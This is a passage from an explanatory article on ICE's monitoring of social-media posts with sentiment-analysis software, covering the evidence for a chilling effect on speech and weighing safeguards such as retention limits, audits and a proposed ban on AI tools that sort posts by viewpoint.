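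Court testimony covers fewer people than a survey but in more detail. In a separate case over the arrest of pro-Palestinian students and academics, a federal judge in Boston heard from professors who were legal residents. Megan Hyska, a Canadian philosopher at Northwestern University, testified that she had held back an opinion article critical of the administration. The judge ruled in September 2025 that officials had violated the First Amendment by singling out non-citizens for their political speech. Unlike survey respondents, witnesses can be cross-examined, but the lawyers had chosen these witnesses because they were affected.

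The effect of the monitoring is also difficult to separate from that of the arrests. Hyska was reacting to news that agents were detaining people like her, and she might have done the same if they had found those people without any software. Not everyone falls silent, either. Gonyea has continued to post publicly since the agents' visit, even though strangers have published details of where she lives.

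A fair estimate of the chilling effect of ICE's programme would compare posts about ICE before and after the Monitor's report, as Penney did with Wikipedia. It was too early to do this in the first week of December 2026, and other news about ICE would complicate the comparison. The older studies make some chilling likely but give no reliable way to predict how much.

### Safeguards against the two harms

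Monitoring events instead of people mainly limits mission creep. A system that counts reports of gunfire near an ICE building can warn the staff without storing anyone's name, so it leaves no files for officials to reuse. But protests are events too, and ICE's contractors could monitor them without naming any protesters. The authority would therefore need to publish a short list of the events it monitors, such as shootings, fires and explosions. People who trusted the list would have less reason to censor themselves.

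Deleting posts quickly protects people if the purpose of the monitoring or the government later changes. If an agency deletes a post after 30 days, nobody can search it five years later for views that have since become suspect. The rule must also cover whatever the agency copies from the post. Under the earlier ICE document, daily reports contain screenshots and count as federal records, and the contractor must hand over all its records when the contract ends, so deleting the original post would achieve little. Retention limits also don't prevent misuse in the first month, when an agent would already have time to visit someone.

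Published error rates help with false alarms but do not directly address mission creep. A program that identified every critic of ICE without a mistake would be more dangerous to free speech than an inaccurate one. Publication could still restrain mission creep indirectly, because an agency cannot measure errors without stating what the program is supposed to find. ICE's earlier document sets no accuracy target for its sentiment analysis.

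An outside audit is probably the best protection against mission creep. Auditors could compare the search terms, the instructions and a sample of flagged posts with the stated purpose, and would notice if "threat" had come to include criticism. In its document, ICE reserves the right to audit the contractor, probably monthly, quarterly and yearly. Those audits let ICE check whether the contractor is following its instructions, but not whether it should have given them. The Dutch inspectorate, which is separate from the officials it supervises, was able to report that some of their work had continued without a legal basis. Audits reduce the chilling effect only if the public can read the findings.

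A ban on sorting posts by viewpoint addresses both harms most directly. The software could flag posts that threaten violence against a person or place, but not posts that are negative towards ICE. People could then criticise the agency without worrying that a program was counting them as opponents. ICE would lose little, because it could still count threats without counting negative references.

Growing hostility may give early warning of attacks, as ICE might argue, but the agency's statement of objectives offers no evidence of this, and opinion and violence are not always correlated. Ceron and colleagues found that countries where tweets were more favourable to Islamic State sent it fewer fighters. A ban would be hard to enforce, since a program designed to detect only threats may still flag angry critics more often than angry supporters. Auditors would have to test it with equally angry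 posts from both sides.

In *Stop the Chill* (October 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to turn part of this idea into law by forbidding law enforcement agencies that receive federal money from buying or using AI tools that analyse the sentiment of whole populations' online speech. The group points out that such monitoring has affected both sides of politics. In 2021 the US Postal Service tracked right-leaning accounts on Parler and Telegram that discussed protests against lockdowns.

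The proposal would reach many local police forces as well as federal agencies, because many of those forces take federal grants. It would also stop harmless uses, such as a police press office measuring the public mood after an attack. Agencies and vendors could still get around its wording. ICE could argue that searching for its own name does not cover a whole population, and a vendor could sell the same software as "threat scoring". A ban defined by the software's output, a judgement of whether someone favours or opposes the government, would be harder to avoid.

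Even that ban would protect visa applicants only if it explicitly named immigration officials, because applicants are not a whole population and an officer can read their accounts without software.
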